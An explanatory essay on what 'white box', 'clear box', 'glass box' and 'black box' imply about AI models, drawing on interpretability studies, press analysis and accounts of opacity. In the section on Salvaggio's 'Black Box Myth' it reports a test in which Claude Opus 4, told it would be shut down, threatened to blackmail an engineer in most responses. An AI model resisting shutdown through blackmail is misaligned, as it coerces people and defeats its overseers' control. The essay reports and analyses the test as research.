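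They also disagreed about how useful access would be with other kinds of AI. Pope and Belrose pointed out in their essay that developers can reset a model and repeat an experiment exactly. Byrnes objected that some future systems may keep learning while they are in use, so a result from yesterday's system may not hold for today's. Belrose answered that developers could include this learning in their experiments. This disagreement was about what people could learn from access, and it didn't depend on the term "white box".

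### Would "clear box" have helped?

"Clear box" would probably have made the confusion worse. It suggests more strongly than "white box" that people understand the model, so Soares's objection would have applied even more directly to a claim that neural networks are clear boxes. It also sounds at least as reassuring, so it would have kept the connotations that Byrnes complained about.

The name "glass box" has the same problem. Winter and colleagues write in their introduction that "glass boxes" would be a more accurate name for deep learning models, because people can look inside and see what each component is doing. In the same paragraph, they add that humans can't comprehend the decision process as a whole.

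"Clear" also leaves out the part of the claim that mattered most to Pope, that the weights can be changed efficiently. "Open box" would be closer, but an engineer can also edit a compiled program, and usually can't run gradient descent on it. Gradient descent works on a neural network because the network is differentiable, meaning that someone can calculate how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss, and none of the names for the box conveys this.

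In security, "clear-box attack" would probably confuse few readers, because they already expect the term to describe what the attacker knows. "Clear-box access" would suit an audit less well, because it suggests that the auditor can only look at the model, while white-box access as Casper and colleagues define it also lets her train the model further.

The one advantage of "clear" is that it leads people to ask "clear to whom?" An applicant's points score is clear to anyone who can add. If Belrose had called neural networks "clear", the answer would have been gradient descent, the algorithm used to train them.

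## What do interpretability researchers call transparent models, and do people understand them?

Interpretability researchers call a model that people can read a "glass box", "white box", "transparent box" or "interpretable model". They usually classify models by form, so a decision tree counts as a glass box even if it has thousands of possible outcomes. In experiments with 3,800 people, participants were better at guessing a model's predictions when the model was both visible and very simple. But they followed it no more closely than a hidden model, and in three of the four experiments they were worse at correcting its mistakes.

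### Names for readable models

Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, use "transparent box" for a model designed to be readable from the start rather than explained afterwards. They report that researchers recognise a small set of models as easy to understand: decision trees, rules and linear models. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, as the lender's points score does.

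The developers of Microsoft's InterpretML software package write "glassbox" as one word. According to IEEE, the package keeps glassbox models separate from tools that explain blackbox models after training. IEEE also gives the usual argument for choosing a glass box when decisions are important, which is that a readable model serves as its own explanation, while explaining an opaque model takes a second model that may be wrong.

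Cynthia Rudin calls a model a black box if it is secret or too complicated to understand, and she calls the models she recommends "interpretable". Christoph Molnar uses the same term in his textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*. The term avoids the choice between "white box" and "clear box", but it doesn't specify who has to be able to interpret the model.

Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai (2020), in *Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations*, use "glass box" and "white box" for the same class of models. A model belongs to this class if it includes an explanation of how it predicts, or if someone can add one fairly directly. Their examples are decision trees and logical rules.

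Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, also use the two names as synonyms, but they say opacity depends on the audience. A model can be opaque to its developers, to experts in the field where people use it, or to ordinary users, and it is a glass box for any of these groups that can understand it. Suppose a hospital predicts kidney failure with a formula that combines six blood measurements. The formula is a glass box for the developer, who can follow the arithmetic, and for a kidney specialist, who can judge whether the six terms make medical sense. It is a black box for a patient who can do neither.

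Afroogh and colleagues don't keep to this consistently. Elsewhere in the same glossary, they define interpretable AI as a glass box that developers and domain experts can understand directly, which leaves out the patient. In a third entry, they write that a transparent model lets "an observer" trace the whole path to a decision, but they don't specify which observer.

The glossary also makes transparency the defining feature of interpretable AI. Other researchers separate the two, as in the title of *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025). The lender's secret points score would fit that title because it is comprehensible but not accessible.

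None of these works counts how often researchers use each name, and IEEE gives no figures for its statement that engineers more often write "white box". The examples show that all the names are in use, but not which is most common.

### Three levels of transparency

Bennetot, Franchi and colleagues (2022), in *Greybox XAI*, list three degrees of transparency, each stricter than the one before:

- *Algorithmic transparency* means that a user can understand the process that leads from an input to an output.
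- *Decomposability* means that she can also understand every part of the model, including each input, parameter and calculation, without extra tools.
- *Simulatability* means that the model is simple enough for her to think through as a whole.

The lender's points score meets all three conditions. A nearest-neighbour model also follows a simple procedure, copying the outcome of the most similar past case. But if a lender measures similarity with 200 numbers that another program extracted from bank transactions, nobody may know what the numbers stand for. In that case, the model is algorithmically transparent but not decomposable.

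Bennetot and colleagues consider six types of model to be always algorithmically transparent, including linear regression, decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods. A model of one of these types may reach a higher level of transparency, depending on details such as how many inputs it has and whether they are understandable. Researchers therefore know that a model's size affects its transparency, even though they often give small and large models the same name.

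The lowest level is hard to define. Someone could describe how a neural network gets from input to output in a few sentences, because each layer only multiplies, adds and applies a simple function. If understanding that much were enough, neural networks would be transparent too. Bennetot and colleagues class deep networks as opaque, so they must want a user to understand more than this general procedure, but they don't specify how much more.

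### Eight outcomes or eight thousand

A decision tree shows how much the levels can differ within a single type of model. In a binary tree every question has two answers, and each answer leads either to another question or to an outcome, called a leaf. The depth is the largest number of questions that any one case has to go through. Each extra level can double the number of leaves, so a tree of depth *d* has at most 2*ᵈ* of them:

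2³ = 8

2¹³ = 8,192

| | Depth 3 | Depth 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Most possible leaves | 8 | 8,192 |
| Most possible questions in the tree | 7 | 8,191 |
| Most questions for one applicant | 3 | 13 |
| Time to read the whole tree, at five seconds a question | 35 seconds | More than 11 hours |

A person could memorize the smaller tree but not the larger one, even though both consist of the same kind of question, such as whether an applicant has missed a payment.

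In *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users subjected to AI cyberattacks*, McAreavey, Liu and colleagues (2024) use "glass-box" and "inherently interpretable" to describe a model's form, which they distinguish from whether people can comprehend it. They give the example of a decision tree with thousands of nodes. They call it a glass box because every node has an intuitive meaning and a person can easily trace the path to a prediction, but they think people are unlikely to comprehend a tree of that size.

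An applicant who wants to know why the lender refused her can still use the large tree, because she has to follow only her own 13 questions, which takes about a minute. An auditor who wants to know whether the tree is fair to everyone has to examine all 8,191 questions. Guidotti and colleagues call the applicant's kind of understanding local and the auditor's global. A longer branch could make even local understanding difficult. Kovalerchuk and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily make sense of a single branch with 50 conditions.

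Researchers often judge how hard a model is to understand by its size, such as the depth of a tree or the number of rules. In 2018 Guidotti and colleagues found that none of the work they reviewed had measured how long people took to understand an explanation.

Kovalerchuk and colleagues cite a definition that does require a test with people. A group studies a model briefly, puts it away, and uses it from memory to classify new cases. The model's comprehensibility for that group is the average share of cases its members classify correctly. If borrowers study the lender's score for two minutes and then classify an average of 17 out of 20 new applicants correctly, the score's comprehensibility for them is 85%. A group of accountants might classify more applicants correctly with the same formula.

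### Are linear models easy to interpret?

Kovalerchuk and colleagues reject Molnar's claim that linearity makes a model easy to interpret. They think it holds only when the inputs measure the same kind of thing, such as a share's price on different days. A medical model may add a multiple of a patient's blood pressure to a multiple of her temperature, and doctors have no use for such a sum.

They also warn against reading a large weight as a sign that an input is important, because the weight depends on the units. Suppose a model sorts parcels by this score (the numbers are invented), with length in decimetres and mass in kilograms:

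*score* = 2 × *length* + 5 × *mass*

Mass seems to be more important than length. If the developer measures length in metres instead, the same model becomes:

*score* = 20 × *length* + 5 × *mass*

Length now seems more important, but a 4-kilogram parcel 3 decimetres long scores 26 either way, since 2 × 3 + 5 × 4 equals 20 × 0.3 + 5 × 4.

The point about units is sound, but the objection to adding different quantities is weaker. A weight can convert its input into the units of the output, which makes the sum easy to understand. A lender's score converts a steady job and a clean payment record into points, and a model of house prices converts bathrooms and floor area into dollars.

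As a remedy, Kovalerchuk and colleagues suggest replacing a linear formula with a series of stepwise rules, each covering a range of lengths and masses. A user then needs to read only the rule for her own parcel. However, a short formula becomes a long list of rules that only approximates it.

They also distinguish *explainable* models from *explained* ones. A rule that uses three measurements is explainable if a doctor understands it and knows how to apply it, even if she has no idea why it should work. It is explained only when it also fits what she knows about medicine. Science often starts with explainable rules too, as when Johannes Kepler described how the planets move before anyone had a theory of why. None of the three levels of transparency requires a model to be explained.

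### White-box transformers

Some researchers call a neural network a "white box" because of how they derived its design. A transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, turns pieces of text or images, called tokens, into lists of numbers and changes them layer by layer. *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (Yu, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) starts by defining good lists. They should be compact, so that tokens fall into a few simple groups, and sparse, so that most of the numbers are zero.

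They then derive each layer as a step towards this objective. One part of the layer makes the lists more compact, and the other makes them sparser. The layers work somewhat like gradient descent, but they improve the input's representation instead of the network's weights. They call the resulting network CRATE.

The designers of CRATE can say what each layer is for, which engineers often can't do with an ordinary transformer. But the layers' weights are still learned in training, and the objective doesn't determine in advance what any particular weight will stand for, so a user can't learn from the objective why the network mistook a dog for a wolf.

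"White box" therefore means something different for CRATE than for a small decision tree. For CRATE, the meaning is closer to Norbert Wiener's, a device that people build to a plan, and to engineers' habit of naming a model after its origin. Nobody could simulate a large CRATE network in their head, so calling it a "clear box" would lead most readers to expect too much.

### Guessing the price of an apartment

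*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested how people use a transparent model. Participants saw eight facts about each of several apartments on New York's Upper West Side, such as floor area and distance from the subway, and estimated the apartments' prices with the help of a linear model.

For the first experiment the researchers recruited 1,250 people online and divided them at random into five groups of about 250. Four groups had a model. It used either two of the facts or all eight, and it was either "clear", with its weights on the screen, or a "black box", with its weights hidden. The fifth group had no model. The formula with two inputs was:

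*price* = $350,000 × *bathrooms* + $1,000 × *square feet* − $260,000

An apartment with one bathroom and 750 square feet comes to $840,000. The weight for a bathroom is 350 times the weight for a square foot, but the floor area contributes more than twice as much to this price as the bathroom does, so Kovalerchuk and colleagues are right to warn against comparing weights.

Participants practised on ten apartments and then saw twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The versions with two and eight inputs gave the same prediction to the nearest $100,000 for all but one of the apartments, so differences between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model, not from how good it was.

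The version of the paper published in 2021 gives average results for the ten ordinary apartments in the test:

| Model | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Distance of own estimate from the model's prediction | Error in estimating the real price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, two inputs | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Clear, eight inputs | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Black box, two inputs | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
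| Black box, eight inputs | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | | | $331,000 |

People who saw the clear model with two inputs guessed its predictions best, but they were still wrong by $132,000 on average. Applying the formula would have left only a rounding error, so many of them evidently didn't do the sum, even though the model was simple enough to simulate.

The clear model with eight inputs had the worst results in every column, leaving aside people with no model. The researchers had not predicted this pattern and noticed it after the experiment, but it appeared again in their second experiment. Showing people a long formula may therefore leave them no better off than hiding it.

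The model's predictions were more accurate than the participants' own, so participants would have done better to follow it more closely. But people given the clear two-input model followed it no more closely than people given the hidden eight-input model followed theirs. The researchers had planned for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of at least $50,000 between these groups, so they could easily have missed a much smaller one.

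### Missing the third bathroom

The last two apartments tested whether people would notice when the model's prediction was bad. One was invented, with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model values it at $1,516,000, but would value it at $816,000 with one bathroom. It therefore adds $700,000 for two extra bathrooms that few people in a one-bedroom apartment would want.

Participants with a clear model could see its weights, which gave them all the information they needed to notice the problem. But they stayed closer to the inflated prediction than participants with a hidden model.

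The other trap was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It sold for $649,000, while the two-input model predicted $1.19 million. The groups didn't differ significantly in how far they moved away from the model's predictions. In a later analysis, though, the researchers found that people with a clear model estimated the real price less accurately than people with a hidden one. People with no model were more accurate than either group.

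New York's prices might have confused participants who lived elsewhere, so the researchers ran a second experiment with the prices divided by ten and 750 new participants. The main results were the same.

For the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model and then had a chance to revise their estimates. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the model:

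*weight of advice* = *change in the person's estimate* / *original distance from the model's prediction*

Someone who first guesses $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and changes the guess to $1 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. The researchers found no significant difference in weight of advice between the clear model with two inputs and the hidden model with eight. This time, people with a clear model were no worse at correcting its mistakes.

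The researchers had two explanations for the change. The weights on the screen might have distracted people from the unusual number of bathrooms. People were more likely to notice it if they thought about the apartment first. Or people with a clear model might have made worse estimates because they were good at guessing what the model would predict. In the first two experiments, they guessed its inflated prediction fairly well, and that high number was still in front of them when they gave their own estimate.

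In a fourth experiment, with 800 people, the researchers removed the step of guessing the prediction. People with a clear model still did worse on two invented apartments, so the second explanation can't fully account for the difference. The researchers also showed half of the participants a message saying the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those who saw the message, there was no significant difference between the clear model and the hidden one.

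This result fits the idea that too much information distracted people, but doesn't prove it. The message told participants exactly what to look for, so it might have helped them regardless of why they made mistakes.

The experiments have other limits. The participants were members of the public paid a small flat fee, not estate agents, and they all used the same kind of model. Those with a two-input model also knew six facts that the model did not use, which could have given them good reason to depart from its predictions. A doctor who uses the same formula every day may also learn its weaknesses in a way that someone who uses a model for only twelve apartments does not.

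Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the invented apartments by looking at the model's weights and seeing that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. They point out that this would have been harder with a black box. Seeing the weights helped with finding a fault, even though it hindered people trying to estimate a price.

### Bicycles and radiators

A quick web search found no 2025 or 2026 study that directly replicates the apartment experiments. The closest recent study is *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025), which repeated an older experiment on why people reject advice from algorithms and added a transparent model. The 280 participants predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the time and the weather.

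The 141 people in the "white-box" groups saw a graph for each input showing how that input raised or lowered the prediction, while the 139 in the "black-box" groups saw no graphs. The white-box groups were wrong by about 109 bicycles on average and the black-box groups by about 116, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.09). Seeing the graphs didn't significantly increase people's willingness to use the model either.

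Letting people adjust the predictions did make them more willing to use the model. This fits the earlier experiment that Bohlen and colleagues were repeating, and suggests that having some control over the result may do more to persuade people than seeing inside the model. The study can't rule out a small benefit from the graphs. Unlike the apartment experiments, it found no evidence that seeing inside the model did harm.

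In both studies people met an unfamiliar model for less than an hour. McAreavey and colleagues gave theirs more time. In early 2023, 18 people in ten British households spent seven weeks with a heating app called Squid, which set the temperature of a room according to the current price of energy. The model was a straight line with one input, and it started out as:

*target temperature* = 22 − 0.245 × *price*

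The app would aim for 19.55 degrees at a price of 10 and 17.1 degrees at a price of 20. Each time someone changed the temperature by hand, the app adjusted the two numbers to suit that person's preferences. Users could see the line, the two numbers and a history of the changes.

The researchers took the design from an earlier study of a similar app, SmartThermo. They describe the model as arguably among the simplest glass boxes of its kind. They reasoned that if people without AI training couldn't understand it, they were unlikely to do much better with a complicated one.

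In interviews, the researchers found no evidence that anyone misunderstood what the app was doing, and several people correctly explained that it lowered the temperature when energy became expensive. But the researchers also found no particular evidence that users understood how the model changed in response to them.

Nobody connected the line on the chart with the two numbers displayed above it, which were the line's starting point and slope. The app labeled the starting point as the user's preferred temperature if energy were free. Two participants asked how it could know that, since they had never had free energy. They didn't realize, as a statistician would, that the model had extended its line to a price of zero.

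Most participants didn't spend much time on the details. Halfway through, they ranked six parts of the app by how much they used them, from 6 (most) to 1 (least). Everyone gave the panel for changing the temperature a 6, while the detailed charts of the model averaged 1.46. One man said that information was pointless if it didn't lead him to do anything.

In the second half of the study, the researchers attacked the app, for example by feeding it false temperature choices. Participants knew that attacks would come but not when, and some used the displays to work out what had happened. Like the message about unusual apartments, the attacks gave people a particular reason to look at the model.

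Eighteen people are too few to show how common any of this is. They were also well educated, with several academics and a civil engineer among them, so other households might find even this model harder.

### Right answers from the wrong rule

Researchers often test understanding by asking people to predict a model's output, as in the apartment experiments. A person can pass such a test without knowing how the model works. Suppose a borrower believes that the lender approves everyone with a clean payment record. She will be right about every applicant who has missed a payment, since they can't reach 4 points. She will be wrong only about the minority of applicants with clean records who have made too many recent loan applications.

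In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants learned to predict how a simulated AI would classify a series of numbers, using explanations that varied in correctness. More people could state the AI's rule when the explanations were fully correct, but some who predicted its decisions accurately still described the rule wrongly.

The study used a simple, artificial rule and showed participants explanations instead of the model's own workings, so it doesn't show how often this happens with glass boxes. It does mean that the $132,000 error in the apartment experiment measures how well people could predict the model, which may differ from how well they understood it.

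McAreavey and colleagues cite a survey of 312 explainable AI papers from 2014 to 2020, which found that only 22% reported a study with users. They also cite a review of 97 user studies, which found that explanations make people more confident that they understand a system. Confidence is a poor measure of understanding, because people tend to overestimate how well they understand complicated things.

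### Clear to look at and clear to understand

Alpay and Alakkad (2025) make explicit what these names imply. In *Glass-Box Analysis for Computer Systems*, they write that no part of a glass box is hidden from the person looking, who "therefore can trace cause and effect" from one part to another. The apartment experiments cast doubt on whether seeing the parts is enough. Participants with a clear model could see that each bathroom added $350,000 to the estimated price, but many didn't connect this with the absurdly high estimate for a small apartment with three bathrooms.

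Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues use "clear" only to mean that participants can see the model's weights, so the eight-input model was as clear as the two-input one. If "clear" means easy to understand, the eight-input model was not clear to most participants, and the two-input model was only partly clear.

The names "glass box" and "white box" can also lead people to expect too much. Bohlen and colleagues found no significant benefit from a display they called "white-box", and users of Squid ignored much of a model that its designers called "glass-box".

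In these experiments, the researchers changed what people could see of a model and used "clear", "white-box" and "black-box" as labels for the groups. None of the experiments tested the names themselves. To do that, researchers would have to describe the same model to different people as a "clear box", "white box" or "glass box", and ask them before they saw it whether they expected to understand it.

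## What does the phrase "black box" suggest about AI?

In newspapers, "black box" usually suggests that people don't know how something works and that this is bad. Journalists use the phrase for AI, but also for companies, courts and armies. Critics of the phrase think it makes AI sound like a sealed object with a secret inside, which draws attention away from the people who decide how to build and use it. They have a good case, but a company could disclose all those decisions and still be unable to explain a neural network's output.

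### 288 press articles

In *Looking inside the black box* (2025), Attar, Buresch and colleagues studied how German-language journalists used the phrase from 2020 to 2022. A press database returned 5,264 articles, too many to read closely, so the researchers picked eight at random from each month. These 288 articles came from 126 publications, mainly in Germany, Austria and Switzerland.

The researchers labelled the uses of "black box" by subject, such as politics or transport, by the associations suggested by the surrounding words, and by whether they judged the portrayal negative, neutral or positive. "Unknown" and "puzzling", for example, counted as signs of a lack of knowledge. The researchers discussed their labels to keep them consistent but didn't test whether two people working separately would choose the same ones, so another team might get somewhat different figures.

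Journalists called artificial intelligence a "black box" 43 times, less often than finance and the economy (90), transport (58) or politics (45). They also applied the phrase to puberty, Myanmar's army, Switzerland's highest court and the private household, the last because nobody can tell exactly how much food it throws away. Finance may have come first partly because the database contains many business publications.

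A lack of knowledge was the most common association with "black box" overall. For AI, the most common was traceability, which includes demands to be able to follow how a system reached a decision. For instance, one trade publication ran an interview arguing that AI in medical devices, vehicles and industrial systems must not be a black box.

The table shows how Attar and colleagues judged the tone of passages from three subject areas. A passage could get more than one label, and 11 of the 43 about AI did.

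| Subject | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Negative share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and economy | 156 | 42 | 10 | 75% |
| Artificial intelligence | 33 | 16 | 5 | 61% |
| Transport | 46 | 67 | 42 | 30% |

Journalists therefore mostly use "black box" as a criticism when they write about AI, though no more so than when they write about finance. The figures don't show that the phrase itself makes people think worse of AI, because a journalist who worries about automated decisions will write a worried passage whatever she calls the system. To test the phrase's effect, researchers could give readers the same article with or without it. Attar and colleagues think calling AI a black box affects how people conceive of it, but they studied articles, not readers. Their sample also ends a month after ChatGPT's release, so it includes very little of the reporting on chatbots.

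Researchers found that journalists use "black box" as a technical term, but also for things that are hard to understand, hidden on purpose, or hidden with malicious intent. One newspaper called a whole country a black box after its clerical rulers had cut off the internet for six days. A reader who sees the phrase applied to an AI system may therefore not know whether it means that nobody understands the system or that the company is hiding something.

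### The box that keeps a record

Transport has the lowest negative share in the table mainly because many of those articles are about flight recorders. After a plane crash, people are glad when investigators find the black box, because it preserves data that would otherwise be lost and that may show what went wrong. An AI "black box", by contrast, is something people can't get information out of.

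Journalists were less happy about recorders in cars. According to one headline, "Big Brother" would soon be riding along. Drivers know what a recorder stores and who might read it, but not what those people will do with the data.

Law professor Frank Pasquale based his 2015 book, *The Black Box Society*, on two meanings of "black box". According to Rubel's review, he uses it for both the data recorder on an aircraft and a system with mysterious workings. In a black box society, governments and companies watch people closely, while those people can't see what happens to the information collected about them.

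Hiring can work like this too. Suppose an employer gives job applicants an online test that records every answer and how long each one took. A neural network combines this record with the applicant's CV to give a score from 0 to 100, and anyone who scores 70 or more gets an interview. One applicant scores 64. The employer tells her only that she was unsuccessful, so she has no record of how it used the detailed record it has of her.

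The employer could also keep a flight recorder for the model. It would store each applicant's data, the version of the network and the score. If an applicant complained, an investigator could rerun the model and check whether, say, someone had entered the wrong dates for her last job.

### Objections to the metaphor

Bucher (2016), in *Neither Black Nor Box*, accepts that the black box is a useful image for how hard it is to learn about algorithms, but calls it "somewhat of a distraction" from other questions. She recommends studying algorithms with well-known research methods. For example, a researcher could interview the employer's recruiters and learn that they sometimes invite people who score 68 if a manager recommends them, which she would never discover by examining the network.

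In *How Do Social Media Algorithms Appear?*, Longo (2025) objects that the "black box" metaphor treats algorithms as self-contained things that exist only "behind the scenes", when they develop through their interactions with users. A footnote gives the example of Google's flu tracker, which estimated the spread of flu from people's searches. Google also suggested flu-related searches as people typed, which helped produce the searches the tracker relied on.

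The same could happen in hiring. If applicants hear that the network gives higher scores to CVs containing the word "leadership", they will add it to theirs, and the employer may later train a new network on those CVs. Someone could still draw a bigger box around the network, the applicants and the recruiters, but it would contain mostly people. Looking inside the network may still be useful, but the objection shows that it isn't enough.

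Longo and Kudina (2026), in *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, add that knowing how an algorithm works is different from knowing what is at stake when people use it. They compare confusing the two to a mistake described by the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in which a visitor sees Oxford's colleges and libraries and then asks where the university is, as if it were one more building. In their view, people who search the code for an algorithm's political meaning are also looking for the wrong kind of thing.

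They point out that people can understand a hidden system well enough to act on it. Some drivers have worked out how to take advantage of Uber's surge pricing, which raises fares when demand is high, without seeing the algorithm. But a driver who learns when fares go up still can't tell from her own fares whether the company pays women less than men for the same trip. The rejected applicant has even less evidence, because she has only one result.

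### Decisions that only look mysterious

In *The Black Box Myth*, Salvaggio (2025) argues that AI companies benefit from confusion about what people can and can't know. One of his examples is a test in which Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 emails from a fictional company. In the scenario, an engineer planned to shut the model down, and the emails implied that he was cheating on his wife. The model threatened to blackmail him in 84% of the responses. Axios reported this and reminded readers that the inner workings of such models are a black box. Salvaggio objects that the testers wrote the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being shut down.

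Another example is Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk promised would seek the truth. According to Salvaggio, much of its distinctive character came from one line in its system prompt, the instructions a company gives a model before a user types anything. The line told Grok to challenge mainstream narratives if necessary. A person wrote that line, and anyone who saw it could understand it.

Salvaggio sums up the difference as "Interpretability is not transparency". A company can be transparent without understanding its network, by publishing its system prompts, its training data, the standards it used to assess the data, and the ways it alters users' text. The employer in the example could likewise disclose that it trained the network on its own past hiring decisions, that slow answers may lower the score, and that a manager chose 70 as the pass mark. If those past decisions favoured men, the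 network will probably favour them too, and the employer can't blame that bias on the network being opaque.

Salvaggio's argument is less convincing when it goes beyond these decisions. The scenario explains why blackmail was a likely response, but not why the model chose it 84% of the time instead of 20%. He concedes that nobody yet understands how the network's internal connections work, so he accepts that neural networks are opaque and objects to how people use the phrase "black box".

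### Secrecy, skill and scale

In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell (2016) classifies opacity by its cause, which helps show which problems disclosure can solve. The causes are corporate or state secrecy, a lack of technical skill, and the way machine learning works and the scale on which people use it. The hiring model is opaque for all three reasons.

In the case of secrecy, the employer knows what data the model uses and where the pass mark is, but hasn't told the applicant. The remedy is disclosure. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) calls this "shallow opacity" because the people in power could justify the decision to the applicant if they wanted to.

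**Lack of skill.** Even if the employer publishes all its code, data and weights, an applicant who can't program won't know why she got a 64. She needs a plain-language explanation, some training, or an expert who can read the files for her.

Geiger, in *New article about algorithmic systems in Wikipedia*, found this kind of opacity on a site with hardly any secrecy. Almost all the code that keeps Wikipedia running is public, including the machine-learning models that separate good edits from bad ones, and the developers discuss their work in public. Newcomers can still find the site baffling. An experienced editor can justify deleting an article by writing "CSD#A7", which a newcomer won't understand. Even a programmer has to learn how Wikipedia uses its code. After years of studying the site, Geiger sometimes finds the amount of open material overwhelming.

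Because of the network's scale, even an expert who has the files and knows how to read them can't follow how millions of weights combine to give an applicant's score of 64. The employer could replace the network with a simpler model, such as a short points score. Otherwise, the expert can test the network from outside. If she removes a gap in the applicant's employment history and the score rises to 73, the gap had lowered the score, though she still won't know how the network used it.

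Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, argue that people can sometimes establish that a model is reliable without examining its inner workings. Their example is making images of black holes from radio telescope data. The data are sparse enough to fit many different images, and arrive faster than astronomers can analyse them. Machine learning could speed up the analysis. Doboszewski and Elder would trust it only where other methods provide independent checks, but in those cases they see little need for interpretable models.

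This remedy works less well for hiring. Astronomers can apply several methods to the same data and compare the images, but an employer never finds out how well the people it rejected would have done the job. A reliable model can also treat someone unfairly. As Müller points out, people who ask why a system rejected them usually want a justification, not just a cause. Evidence that the model is right about most applicants doesn't give a particular applicant that justification.

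### After everything is public

Training can also be opaque. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, distinguish *prediction opacity*, which is not knowing what patterns a trained network uses, from *learning opacity*, which is not understanding how its weights develop during training. For the hiring model, prediction opacity is about which patterns in a CV the network uses, while learning opacity is about why training on these past decisions led it to use them. Doboszewski and Elder list several other philosophers who make similar distinctions.

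Publishing everything doesn't remove learning opacity. Engineers with the code, the training data and all the settings can repeat every step of the training, but they often can't predict, even roughly, how a change in the settings will affect the result.

Stein and Raidl illustrate the problem with a rule that biologists use to model how a population changes from one generation to the next:

*next x* = 4*x*(1 − *x*)

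Starting from 0.51, the first step gives 4 × 0.51 × 0.49 = 0.9996, and the tenth gives about 0.53. Starting from 0.52, the tenth step gives about 0.996. The rule is public and anyone can do the arithmetic, but few people could guess either result without doing it.

Neural networks can also be sensitive to how training starts. Stein and Raidl cite an experiment in which a network learned to classify images when engineers used one method to choose its random starting weights, but failed to learn when they used another. At every training step, the change to each weight also depends on the current values of the others, so it is hard to trace a result to a single cause.

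The employer could train the network ten times from different starting weights and check whether the applicant always scores below 70. If she sometimes scores above it, her rejection was partly luck. This test would reveal the problem but not explain it. Stein and Raidl suspect that some learning opacity is irreducible, because removing its causes would fundamentally change how networks learn. They may be right, but engineers can also use experiments like the one on starting weights to learn which choices to avoid, and so at least reduce learning opacity.

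Müller describes another kind, "deep opacity", which concerns data. Nobody can know everything that future methods might find in a data set, especially when combined with other data. For example, the employer can't promise that nobody will ever detect an illness from how quickly applicants answered the test. The remedy is to collect less data or add random noise to it.

Suppose the employer wants to know how many of the 2,000 applicants have ever lost a job because of illness. Each applicant secretly tosses a coin. Those who get heads answer truthfully, and those who get tails answer yes or no at random. About 1,000 people answer at random, and about 500 of them say yes. If 660 applicants say yes, then about 160 of the 1,000 truthful answers were yes, or 16%. The employer learns the overall share but can't tell whether any particular yes is true. The method therefore can't be used to score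 individuals, so an employer who wants to protect applicants would have to leave the question out of the model.

### One opposite for several problems

Each kind of opacity affects different people and needs a different remedy:

| Source of opacity | Who is affected? | Remedy for the hiring model |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Applicants and outside experts | Disclose the data, the rules and the design decisions |
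| Lack of skill | Applicants who can't read the files | Explain in plain language, teach, or provide an expert |
| Scale | Everyone, including the developers | Use a simpler model, or test and try to explain the network |
| Training | Everyone, including the developers | Repeat the training and study how networks learn |
| Unknown future uses of data | Everyone | Collect less data or add noise |

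A model is a "black box" if it has any of these five problems, so "white box" and "clear box" fit only a model that has none of them. The same follows from Rudin's definition, which lists two problems. But someone who calls a model a "white box" or a "clear box" may have checked for only one problem.

The word "box" adds to the problem because it suggests that a model can be opened in one step. Longo and Kudina describe a movement in AI research that wants important algorithms to become "white boxes" or "glass boxes", transparent to their developers, their users and the people they affect. No single step could achieve this for the hiring model. Publishing its weights, for example, would address only secrecy. Replacing "white" with "clear" or "glass" doesn't help, because each name still suggests a single act of opening.
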